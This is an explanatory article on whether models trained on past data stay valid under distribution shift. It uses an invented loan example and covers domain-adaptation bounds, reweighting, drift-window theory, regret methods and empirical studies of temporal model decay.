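# Whether Strategies Learned from Past Data Stay Valid, and Machine Learning Applied to Its Own Past Projects

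## What does it mean for a learned strategy to stop being valid?

Machine learning finds rules in records instead of having people write them by hand. For example, a bank keeps files on past loans, with each applicant's details and whether they repaid. A program searches for a rule that predicts repayment from those details, and the bank applies the rule to new applicants. A learned strategy is a rule found this way that maps situations to predictions or actions. Practitioners usually call the rule a model and the search for it training. Spam filters, hospital risk scores and product recommendations all work this way.

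Learning a strategy from past data assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones in whatever respects the strategy depends on, and often they don't. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Model decay is the decline, over time since the last training, in a model's accuracy or in how closely its forecast probabilities match actual frequencies. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, the statistician Hand (2006) suspected that the assumption of an unchanged distribution fails more often than it holds.

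### What a held-out test measures

Builders normally test a model before putting it to use. They shuffle the records, train the model on some of them and score it on the rest, the held-out data. Because the model has not seen these cases, the test exposes a rule that has merely memorised its training records. But all the records come from the same years, the same branches and the same lending policy, so the score describes performance only under those conditions. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that a model can score well on such a test and still fail on later data.

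A little notation makes the gap exact. Let P(x, y) be the probability, under the conditions that produced the records, of meeting a case with input x and outcome y. Let Q(x, y) be the same probability under the conditions of deployment, meaning actual use. A loss function ℓ scores each answer, say 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one. The rule f then has two expected losses:

Training: L_P(f) = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

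Deployment: L_Q(f) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Both sums run over every combination of input and outcome, use the same rule and loss function, and differ only in their weights. (Theoretical work such as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses the terms "source domain" and "target domain.") A held-out test estimates only L_P, but it estimates it well. If the true error rate is 8%, a test on 2,000 held-out loans has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and a test on 200,000 has a standard error of about 0.06.

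L_Q can be close to 1 even when L_P is small. The *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so cats are now labeled dogs and dogs are labeled cats. Every right answer becomes wrong and vice versa, so L_Q equals 1 − L_P, and an error rate of 8% becomes 92%. Nobody could detect this change from the inputs alone.

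A more realistic example involves no flipping. Suppose the bank's rule is wrong about every seasonal worker, and seasonal workers made up one in a thousand past applicants, so these errors add 0.1 percentage points to L_P. If the bank then opens a branch in a harvest town where only seasonal workers apply, L_Q is 100%. If the records had contained no seasonal workers, L_P could have been zero. A low training loss therefore does not limit the deployment loss unless one assumes something about how P and Q are related.

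### Three kinds of shift in one loan model

For example, a bank might use a loan model whose only input is whether the applicant missed a bill payment in the past year. The records come from a period when the bank lent to everyone. The model predicts a 5% risk of default for applicants with a clean record and 80% for those with a missed payment, and the bank now refuses applicants with a missed payment. An error is either an approved applicant who defaults or a refused one who would have repaid. The numbers are all invented and are per 1,000 applicants.

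| Conditions | Applicants (clean / missed) | Actual defaults (clean / missed) | Defaults forecast | Errors of the rule | Errors from approving everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 800 / 200 | 40 / 160 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Covariate shift | 500 / 500 | 25 / 400 | 425 | 125 | 425 |
| Label shift | 875 / 125 | 20 / 80 | 144 | 65 | 100 |
| Concept drift | 800 / 200 | 140 / 60 | 200 | 280 | 200 |

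**Covariate shift** means the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Here the bank advertises in a new district, and half of the applicants now have a missed payment. People in each group default as often as before, so the forecast for each group is still right. Errors still rise from 80 to 125, because more applicants are in the group where the rule is wrong one time in five.

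**Label shift** means that the frequencies of the outcomes change while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. In the training records, 80% of defaulters and 5% of repayers had missed a payment. If the economy improves and the default rate halves while those two percentages hold, the risk for an applicant with a missed payment falls from 80% to 64%, and the risk for one with a clean record falls from 5% to about 2.3%. Despite the name, the probability of an outcome given the input therefore changes too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows in a table of which distributions change under each type of shift. Every applicant's odds of default are multiplied by the same factor, here 4/9, so anyone who learns the new overall default rate can correct all the forecasts at once.

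In **concept drift**, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Suppose the credit bureau stops recording arrears on instalment purchases and starts recording late phone bills. The number of applicants with a "missed payment" happens to stay the same, as does the total number of defaults, but only 30% of the flagged applicants now default, against 17.5% of the others. The bank continues to refuse the flagged group and makes 280 errors. Redefining the outcome can have the same effect even if people behave as before. Hand notes that lenders commonly count a customer as defaulting after three months of arrears, and might reasonably switch to four when the economy changes.

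*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) gives hospital examples of all three problems. A change in patient demographics is covariate shift, the seasonal rise and fall of a disease is label shift, and a new treatment that alters the course of an illness is concept drift. These terms are not used consistently. Many papers call covariate shift "virtual" drift and a changed relation between inputs and labels "real" drift, while Hand uses "concept drift" only for changes in the definitions of the classes.

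In practice, the kinds of shift in the table usually occur together, and one visible change can have several causes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works exactly as before. If nobody has recorded severity, an analyst cannot distinguish this from a real change in the treatment's effect using observational data alone.

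Sometimes the institution using a model causes it to stop being valid. *Comment*, a reply to Hand about credit scoring, observes that lenders may change their systems and procedures at any time, which abruptly changes the data even when the applicants are the same. Applicants may also respond to the rule. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that people who wear Oxford shoes repay and people who wear sneakers default, so it starts deciding by footwear. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, without having become more creditworthy.

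Once a bank begins refusing applicants, it can't fill in the table above from its own files, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This problem is common in consumer lending, where it is called reject inference. Hand warns that judging or rebuilding a rule from accepted customers alone can badly mislead a lender about applicants in general.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

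Any of these shifts can happen at different speeds. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, illustrates the patterns with a woman reading the news. In sudden drift, she becomes interested in New Zealand meat prices on the day she has to write an article about them. In gradual drift, her interest in property grows as she warms to the idea of buying a flat, and for a time her old and new habits mix. In recurring drift, she returns to the biographies of racing drivers now and then, at times nobody can predict exactly. A season with a known date doesn't count, because a modeller can build it into the model. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) also distinguishes incremental drift, in which the old pattern slowly changes into the new one through intermediate states, with no clear boundary between them.

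Labels such as "sudden" and "gradual" depend on the length of the record. A change that takes six months looks sudden in a twenty-year loan file but gradual in a one-year file. The labels still matter in practice, because old records are mostly misleading after a sudden and permanent change but may become useful again when change is recurring.

### Four senses of "valid"

Whether a model is still valid after the data shifts depends on what its users wanted from it. It may still be accurate, calibrated, better than the alternatives, or better than nothing, and it can meet some of these standards without meeting others.

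Accuracy can mean the error rate or the quality of ranking, which is how often a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen repayer. The ranking measure is called the AUROC, and it runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies. If 100 people each have a forecast risk of 5%, about five should default. The AUROC does not measure calibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

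The loan model under label shift behaves similarly. Its AUROC is 0.875 before and after, and its error rate improves from 8% to 6.5%. But its forecasts imply 144 defaults where 100 occur, so interest rates or reserves based on them will be wrong. EuroSCORE, which estimates a heart-surgery patient's risk of dying in hospital, had a comparable problem. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its ranking of patients by risk showed no systematic decline, but its average forecast mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

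A model can also lose accuracy while staying calibrated. Covariate shift made the loan model less accurate but left it perfectly calibrated. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023 and found that repeated updates kept the forecasts of death and pneumonia calibrated but did not restore their accuracy.

A model can stop being better than the alternatives and still be usable. Using data on loans from a large British bank, Hand fitted a simple linear rule and a more elaborate decision tree to every other customer among the first 5,000. On later customers, the tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th. These were two-year loans, so a bank that waited for the outcomes of its first 5,000 customers would have had the tree ready at about the time the 40,000th applied, too late to benefit from its lead. Hand's explanation for the lost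 lead is that the tree had captured finer details of the old population, which are less likely to persist than coarse ones.

Whether a model is better than nothing depends on what "nothing" means. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) describes the medical convention, which is to compare the model with treating everyone and with treating no one, and to call it harmful if it does worse than the better of these at any treatment threshold. For the bank, the baselines are approving everyone and refusing everyone. Under covariate shift, the model makes 125 errors, against 425 for approving everyone, so its marked loss of accuracy is no reason to stop using it. Under concept drift, it makes 280 errors, against 200 for approving everyone, so the bank would do better without it.

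That conclusion assumes that all errors cost the same. If a default costs four times as much as refusing a good customer, the drifted rule costs 700 units (140 defaults at four units each, plus 140 good customers refused at one unit each), while approving everyone or refusing everyone costs 800. The rule is now worth keeping, even though neither it nor the applicants have changed. We therefore can't say whether a model is better than no model until someone has assigned a cost to each kind of error, and those costs also change over time.

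### Rules learned from the records of machine learning

The x in the two sums can describe a machine learning project instead of a borrower, and the outcome is then how the project turned out. Hand's comparison of a tree with a linear rule, for example, left a record of a data set, two methods and a result. Machine learning produces many such records, and one can fit a model to them just as a bank fits one to loans. A rule learned this way might choose the training method for a new task, which the field calls meta-learning. It might also forecast which of several experiments will succeed before anyone runs them. Other learned rules grade the output of models, which people would otherwise have to do.

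Each of these rules has its own P, made up of the tasks, model sizes, software and habits behind the records. Long before such systems were common, Hand argued that no classification method is best everywhere, and that which one wins a comparison depends on the data sets, the performance measure, and which method the experimenter knows how to use well. A rule fitted to published comparisons would depend on all three as well.

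The same kinds of shift can affect machine learning applied to its own past projects. If the records cover only small networks and the new project trains a large one, the project is like the seasonal worker, and a good held-out score doesn't measure how well the strategy will work on it. Label shift occurs if researchers have already found most of the easy improvements. A smaller share of new ideas will then work, and a forecaster trained on the earlier success rate will predict too many successes. Concept drift would occur if a technique that once helped now did nothing because the standard recipe had come to include something with the same effect. A strategy can also be valid in one sense but not another. A forecaster may rank ideas correctly but badly misjudge their chances of success, and a method-chooser may pick decent settings that still do worse than the default any engineer would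 have used.

When a team uses a learned rule to choose its experiments, it doesn't run the ones that score badly, so it has no results for them, just as there is no outcome for a refused applicant. The team then trains the next version of the rule on records that the previous version selected.

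## What can be guaranteed when the future differs from the past?

Theorists have worked out which relationships between the old conditions P and the new conditions Q are strong enough to limit the deployment loss. Most of their results concern classification, where a rule outputs yes or no and its loss is its error rate.

### A bound with a term nobody can check

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a builder who picks a rule f from some class of candidate rules, such as all rules that approve applicants above an income cutoff. They proved that every rule in the class satisfies

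L_Q(f) ≤ L_P(f) + ½ · dist(P, Q) + λ

plus an allowance for sampling error when the distance comes from finite samples.

Any two candidate rules disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The distance dist(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between these shares across all pairs of candidate rules. Calculating it requires no outcomes, and it ignores changes in the inputs that don't affect how often any two rules disagree. One can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance.

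The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of the error rates under P and Q for any single candidate rule.

To prove the bound, let g be the candidate with the smallest sum. If f is wrong about a new case, then either g is wrong about it too or f and g disagree, so L_Q(f) is at most L_Q(g) plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old inputs by at most half the distance. The two can disagree on an old case only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on old inputs is at most L_P(f) + L_P(g). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

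The loan model from the previous section illustrates the bound. Under covariate shift, the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from 20% to 50%, so half the distance is 0.30. The bank's existing rule has the smallest joint error, 0.08 + 0.125 = 0.205. The bound is 0.08 + 0.30 + 0.205 = 0.585, while the true error rate is 0.125. Under concept drift, the inputs don't change, so the distance is zero. The joint error is 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.36, and the bound is 0.08 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.44, while the true error rate is 0.28. The bank can compute the training error of 8% and the distance of zero, but it can't detect the higher error rate from either figure.

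The bank can't compute λ, because λ includes an error rate under the new conditions, which can't be measured without outcomes from those conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those outcomes to estimate λ wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. Any method for estimating accuracy without outcomes also needs a further assumption to make up for the missing data.

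Sometimes background knowledge makes a small λ plausible. The same researchers classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and argued that one rule could probably work for all products, since people use many of the same words to praise or criticize different products. They trained on reviews of other products, such as books and DVDs, and tested on clothing. Training on product types farther from clothing gave higher error, as the bound suggests, so the bound was useful for comparing sources of data. But it was useless for predicting the error rate, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

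A builder who has a few outcomes from the new conditions can train on a weighted mixture of old and new cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculated the weights that minimise a version of their bound. With figures close to those of the review experiment, the best weight on the old data drops to zero once there are about 3,130 labeled reviews of the new product. Past that point, giving any weight to old reviews would make the bound worse, even if the supply of them were infinite, because more old data reduces sampling error but does not reduce the mismatch between products.

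### Why a cleverer method does not help

The bound applies to a method that only fits the old data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a method that also studies the new inputs still needs both a small distance and a small λ, even if covariate shift holds.

The argument works with any finely spaced inputs, such as income. Suppose every applicant in the records earned an odd number of pounds and repaid, while every new applicant earns an even number. The candidate rules are income cutoffs. Two cutoffs disagree only about people whose incomes lie between them, and any such range contains nearly the same share of the odd earners as of the even earners, so the distance between the two groups is tiny. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no income occurs in both groups. Now suppose there are two possible worlds, one where all the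 even earners repay and one where they all default. The learner receives identical records and identical new inputs in both. Whatever rule it produces is wrong about each new applicant in exactly one of the two worlds, so its two error rates add up to 100%, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

Nothing here guarantees that λ is small. A companion theorem covers the opposite situation, where λ is small but the distance is large. There, all the new cases fall in a narrow band at the edge of the old data. Some candidate rule does well on both the old and new cases, but the learner can't determine which one. In both theorems, for every learner and every amount of data, some assignment of outcomes gives an error rate of at least one half with probability at least one half. A small distance and a small λ are together enough for learning, and assuming covariate shift can't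 replace either condition.

The example of odd and even incomes is contrived, and a lender would rightly assume that one extra pound doesn't turn a repayer into a defaulter. These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee, but a method may still succeed. Stronger assumptions don't fully remove the difficulty. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions, and with a perfect rule available in a simple class, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also shows that in some settings most of that data can be new inputs without outcomes, which are often cheap to collect.

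### Reweighting old data

If covariate shift holds and the old data cover the new cases, there is an exact correction. Give each old case the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how much more common its input is under the new conditions than under the old. Since the chance of each outcome given the input is the same under both, the weighted average loss on old cases has the same expected value as the deployment loss. In the loan example, applicants with a missed payment get the weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and those with a clean record get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The rule made 40 errors per 1,000 in each group of the training records. Reweighted, these become 100 and 25, which sum to the 125 errors that the rule actually makes after the shift. The bank could have computed that figure without seeing a single new outcome. It could also train a new rule on the weighted cases.

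The method fails when the old data contain few or no cases like the new ones. At the branch in the harvest town, all the applicants are seasonal workers, but only one in a thousand past applicants was. A file of 2,000 past loans contains about two seasonal workers, each with a weight of 1,000, and everyone else has a weight of zero. If one of the two defaulted, the estimated default rate is 50%. If the file contains no seasonal workers, the formula divides by zero. A bank that refuses everyone with a missed payment creates the same gap in its later records.

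Reweighting can also do harm if covariate shift doesn't hold. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples that go roughly as follows. Old cases have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The right answer is yes up to 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again above 0.9. The candidate rules answer yes below a cutoff and no above it. Ordinary training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth. Then all the new cases arrive with scores above 0.9. Reweighted training counts only the old cases in that range, so it moves the cutoff to 1 and answers yes to all the new cases. This cuts the error rate from 100% to zero if the old relation still holds, but raises it from zero to 100% if the right answer above 0.9 is now no. The learner sees the same data either way, so it can't determine from the data whether to reweight.

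### How much history to use when the world drifts

The discussion so far has assumed one set of old conditions and one set of new ones, but a bank that lends every day faces continual change. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, introduced this problem with Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years and woke to find that the world had changed. They asked how long one can nap between glimpses of the world before losing touch with it. In their model, the correct rule changes a little with each example. Later work lets the inputs change as well.

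Let D be the most that any candidate rule's error rate can change from one case to the next. The builder trains on the latest n cases to choose a rule for the next one. The chosen rule's error rate will exceed the best candidate's for two reasons.

One is sampling error. With n examples, the candidates' measured error rates differ from their true ones by about √(d/n). Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of model complexity equal to the largest number of cases that the class of rules can sort into yes and no in every possible way. For linear rules, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cutoff, the VC dimension is one more than the number of inputs, so with nine inputs, d = 10.

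The other reason is drift. A case from k steps ago came from conditions under which a rule's error rate can differ by up to kD from its error rate on the next case. Averaged over the latest n cases this comes to about nD/2. With constants dropped, as is usual in this theory, the two parts give

excess error ≤ √(d/n) + nD

Using more history (a larger n) reduces the bound's sampling term but increases its drift term. The bound is smallest at n = (d/(4D²))^(1/3), where it equals 3·(dD/4)^(1/3).

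For d = 10 and D = 0.00001, a rule's error rate can change by at most one percentage point per 1,000 cases. The best n is then about 2,900.

| Latest examples used | Sampling part | Drift part | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.01 |

With 100,000 examples, the bound is above 1, which makes it useless because no error rate can exceed 1. A model trained on that much history might still do well if the drift was slower than D or kept reversing, but nothing guarantees it.

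Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, derive the same trade-off with its constants, and stress that one should not expect such bounds to approach zero as data accumulate. Only slower drift or a simpler class of rules lowers the minimum, and because of the cube root, drift must be eight times slower to halve the bound. Barve and Long, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, showed that no algorithm can avoid this limit. To keep the excess error below ε, the drift per example can be at most about ε³/d. For an excess of one percentage point and d = 10, that is one part in ten million. Faster drift is tolerable if some candidate rule is exactly right at every moment and only that rule changes. Helmbold and Long found a limit of about ε²/d for this case, or one part in 100,000 for the same ε and d. Computing power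 is a separate obstacle. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives a fast algorithm for linear rules when some of the labels are wrong, and the algorithm's excess error also grows as the cube root of the drift rate.

The formula also assumes that outcomes arrive immediately. If they arrive after another m cases, every training example is m steps older and the bound rises by mD. Hand's British bank did not have the outcomes of its first 5,000 customers until about 35,000 customers later. At the drift rate in the table, that lag would add 0.35 to the bound, about four times the minimum, and no choice of n would reduce that increase.

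### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The best n depends on D, which nobody knows in advance. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) solved this open problem. Their algorithm starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, from r examples to 2r, it compares every candidate rule's error rate on the latest r examples with its rate on the latest 2r. If sampling error could explain the largest gap, the window doubles. Otherwise, conditions must have changed somewhere in the longer window, and the algorithm stops at r.

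The algorithm never estimates the drift rate, yet its guaranteed error is within a constant factor of the best window's. The guarantee is stronger when the drift is not the worst case. If there was no drift, the algorithm very probably ends up using more than half of the data, and its error keeps shrinking as more arrive. If the world changes by D at every step but always stays within D of where it is now, older methods guarantee only that the error is at most about D^(1/3), while this one guarantees about D plus a sampling error that vanishes with more data. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor. However, the comparison runs over every candidate rule, which is too hard to compute exactly for many classes of rules.

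Later methods reduce that burden or extend the idea. Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare only the fitted solutions. They accept a longer window unless its solution does significantly worse on recent data than the solution from a shorter one, a procedure they call "expansion until proven guilty." They tested it on deciding how many nurses to schedule, using records of emergency department visits in New York City. Relying on data more than six months old cost twice as much as using the previous week alone, and their method cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with the benchmarks.

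Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, adapt the approach to neural networks, which take too much computation to refit for every possible window. They keep several copies of a network that started learning at different times, and favour the copies with the best recent accuracy. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the schedule ensures that some copy has trained on at least a quarter of the data since the last change, and on nothing older. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates how often each of a set of categories occurs, which is a simpler task, and gets tighter bounds by estimating the sampling error from the data.

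### Regret

Another line of theory makes no assumptions about the world and guarantees something weaker. Suppose a learner has K fixed strategies. In each round it follows one of them and then sees how each would have done. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that did best over the whole period.

A simple way to keep regret low is exponential weights. The learner gives every strategy the same weight at first and picks strategies at random in proportion to their weights. After each round it multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a learning rate. Aberlé, Quinn and Saday (2026), in *Look buddy, it's transient, shifting like water*, restate a classical guarantee for this method that holds for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. If the best strategy has total loss L*, the learner's expected total loss is at most

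(η·L* + ln K) / (1 − e^(−η))

Suppose there are 100 strategies, 10,000 rounds and η = 0.05, and the best strategy is wrong 4,500 times, or 45% of the time. The learner's expected number of errors is then at most about 4,708, or 47%, even if an opponent designed the sequence.

But a 47% error rate is too high for most purposes. The guarantee only compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, which may itself be bad. Under drift it often will be, since a strategy that suits one period tends to fail in another. Suppose there are two strategies, A and B. A is always right for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 5,000, and B is the opposite. Each fixed strategy makes 5,000 errors, so a learner that also makes 5,000 has zero regret. Exponential weights performs about this badly, because by the halfway point B's weight is so small that the learner keeps following A almost to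 the end.

A variant called fixed share repairs this by redistributing a small fraction of the total weight among all the strategies after every round, so no strategy's weight gets too small to recover. If that fraction is 1 in 10,000 and η = 1, Aberlé and colleagues' guarantee is at most about 18 expected errors over the whole period. Nearly all of that limit comes from the switch, and each further switch would add about 16. If the better strategy changed more often than once every 16 rounds, the limit would exceed the number of rounds and so be uninformative.

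A stricter standard, dynamic regret, compares the learner in each round with the best rule for that round. Huang and Wang prove near-optimal bounds on dynamic regret, but these bounds grow with the amount of change. According to Baby and colleagues, learning becomes impossible if the number of switches grows in proportion to time.

All the guarantees above require that the learner can see how every strategy would have done. A bank can't see that for the applicants it refuses, so they don't apply to it directly.

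### When the right rule never changes

Shifting inputs seem likely to do much less damage if a single rule stays correct throughout, and Aberlé and colleagues calculated how much less. In their setting, one unknown rule from the class labels every case correctly. An opponent may change the distribution of inputs a limited number of times without announcing it, which divides the record into n periods. They define a quantity, the epoch dimension, that equals the smallest achievable number of mistakes in the worst case, up to a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They compare it with the corresponding quantity when the correct rule may also change between periods.

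The answer depends heavily on the class of rules. For a lookup table with 1,000 separate entries and 20 periods, the quantity is 1,000 if the table never changes and 20,000 if it may, because a learner that has seen an entry in a fixed table knows it for good. For linear rules with nine inputs and 20 periods, the two figures are 181 and 200. A permanent rule hardly helps here, because after each period the opponent can move the inputs to cases near the boundary that the learner's knowledge, though still true, doesn't settle. If no candidate rule is exactly right, the problem is worse still, since a change of inputs alone can change which candidate is best.

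### What every guarantee assumes

Helmbold and Long explained why a guarantee of accuracy needs some limit on change. If a coin toss before each round decided whether the right answer to every question was yes or no, no algorithm could expect to be right more than half the time, however much history it had. They therefore assumed that the right answers change slowly. They also assumed that these changes don't depend on the examples the learner sees, which excludes cases where applicants change their behaviour in response to a bank's model.

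Each positive result above has a limit of this kind. The bound for two sets of conditions is useful only if a single rule does well under both. Reweighting requires that the relation between input and outcome stay fixed and that the old cases cover the new ones. The window calculation requires small steps, and fixed share requires rare switches. Regret bounds need no such limit, but only because they don't guarantee accuracy.

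Past data can't establish that any of these limits will hold for the next case. The adaptive methods can detect that conditions changed last month and drop the older records, but they still assume that the next case will resemble the latest ones. Baby and colleagues point out that when the next case is very different from anything seen before, every algorithm does worse in proportion to the difference.

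## How fast do models lose accuracy on later data?

The bounds in the previous section depend on how fast conditions change, which can't be derived from theory. Researchers usually measure the loss of accuracy with a replay test. They train a model only on records up to some past date and test it on later ones. This imitates deployment without waiting for new data, provided the training data also leave out any outcome not yet known at the cutoff. Hand's comparison of a tree and a linear rule on a bank's later customers was a replay test.

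Repeating the test for every possible cutoff gives a matrix. In this invented example, a bank retrains its loan model each year on all its records so far, and each cell shows the percentage of applicants the model classifies correctly.

| Trained on records through | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 84 |
| 2022 | 92 | 91 | 87 | 85 |
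| 2023 | 91 | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| 2024 | 91 | 91 | 88 | 87 |

The diagonal (92, 91, 88, 87) shows accuracy on the standard test, which uses held-out records from the last training year. The cells to its right show accuracy on later data. Holzinger and Colletti call this table a temporal drift matrix and define decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average of the cells to its right, which here is 89.5 − 86 = 3.5 points.

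Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark, organised several dated data sets for testing models on later data, including school portraits and satellite images. In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) describe the benchmark's main result as a persistent gap between accuracy in the training period and accuracy afterwards. Accuracy fell by roughly 20% on a task using research papers, according to Holzinger and Colletti, and methods designed to handle changes in the data recovered little of that loss.

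### Degradation in 91% of cases

In an early broad study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on each of 32 data sets. The data sets covered next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 US airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 stocks. The models were ridge regression (a linear rule with a penalty on large weights), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), gradient boosting (trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors so far) and a neural network. In all 128 pairs of model and data set, the model predicted well at first, explaining 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome.

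The researchers ran 20,000 simulated deployments. For each one, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model a random number of days later. They scored each model by dividing its mean squared error on the later data by its error at training time, so a score of 2 means that the error doubled. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

That figure is a count of pairs, so it doesn't measure how severe the degradation was or how soon it came. How serious a doubled error is depends on how accurate the model was at first. If the outcome varies as much as before, doubling the error takes a model that explained 90% of the variation down to 80%, but one that explained 70% down to 40%. The pairs are also far from independent, since 26 of the 32 data sets are airports or stocks from the same country, which share weather, airlines and market conditions.

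Models lost accuracy in several ways. In some pairs of model and dataset, the error grew gradually, at most linearly, and occasionally shrank again. In others it rose abruptly after a long period of good accuracy. A neural network trained on weather data stayed accurate for about a year and then failed, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In a third group, the typical error rose little but the spread widened, so the model stayed good on average while its worst results became much worse. Some errors also rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even for flight delays and patient waiting times, where the plotted outcomes had no visible seasonal pattern.

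Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data can't by itself explain this decay, and that its true causes should be corrected in the models. They are right that one can't predict the damage from the data alone, as the two weather models show. But a trained model is a fixed rule, so its expected loss can change only if the cases it is applied to change. If the model is fragile, even a small drift can produce a large loss.

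The data sets look free of drift but may not be. The researchers screened them for abrupt changes in the outcome, but the relation between inputs and outcome can change while each series looks smooth, as in the loan example, where concept drift left the totals unchanged. The relation may also have changed in the hospital data. When Vela and colleagues refitted ridge regression to successive three-month windows of patient waiting times, the weights on patients' age and gender changed sign from one period to another. Short windows give noisy weights, which could explain the sign changes, but a changing relation could also explain them.

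Smooth growth is also a form of drift. After two years of steady growth, a stock's price may exceed every price in the training data, and a random forest can't forecast a price higher than any it was trained on because it averages past outcomes. Picking deployment dates at random only averages over when the drift happened, although the researchers offer it as a way to minimise the effect of drift. A 500-day-old model has still been exposed to 500 days of drift, whichever date it was deployed on.

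### Do accurate models decay faster?

Holzinger and Colletti compared many kinds of neural network on the same three tasks. The task with the longest record is to predict the recorded sex of American high-school seniors from 37,921 portraits dating from 1905 to 2013. They trained 12 networks from scratch. Some were plain networks with no built-in assumptions about images, and others were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in the picture. They also tested nine frozen encoders, which are networks that others had already trained on large image collections, and added only a simple final layer to each. For each of 104 years, they trained every model on all the portraits up to that point, and they repeated everything with five random seeds.

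The best convolutional networks started near 93% accuracy and lost about 14 points on later years, while the smallest plain network started at 69% and lost 7. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the difference to the features each network uses. Convolutional networks pick up sharp local details, and pictures of what influenced their decisions highlight mainly the eyes. These details separate the classes best within a period but become less informative as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Hand gave much the same explanation for the decision tree that lost its lead.

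However, the results depend heavily on how one measures the loss. The last column below divides the points lost by how far the model's starting accuracy was above 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Model | Weights trained | Own period | Later years | Points lost | Share of accuracy above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 2.1 million | 93% | 79% | 14 | 32% |
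| Convolutional, small | 94,000 | 87% | 75% | 12 | 33% |
| Plain, large | 2.1 million | 85% | 73% | 12 | 35% |
| Plain, small | 98,000 | 69% | 62% | 7 | 37% |
| Frozen encoder ConvNeXt | about 2,000 | 80% | 71% | 9 | 31% |
| Frozen encoder DINOv3 | 770 | 66% | 58% | 8 | 50% |

A model that starts at 69% accuracy can lose only 19 points before it does no better than guessing. As a share of its initial accuracy above chance, the small plain network lost slightly more than the convolutional ones. Choosing a model for its low decay would have meant picking one of the least accurate on later years. The large convolutional network was among the fastest to lose points, but it was still the most accurate of all 21 models on those years.

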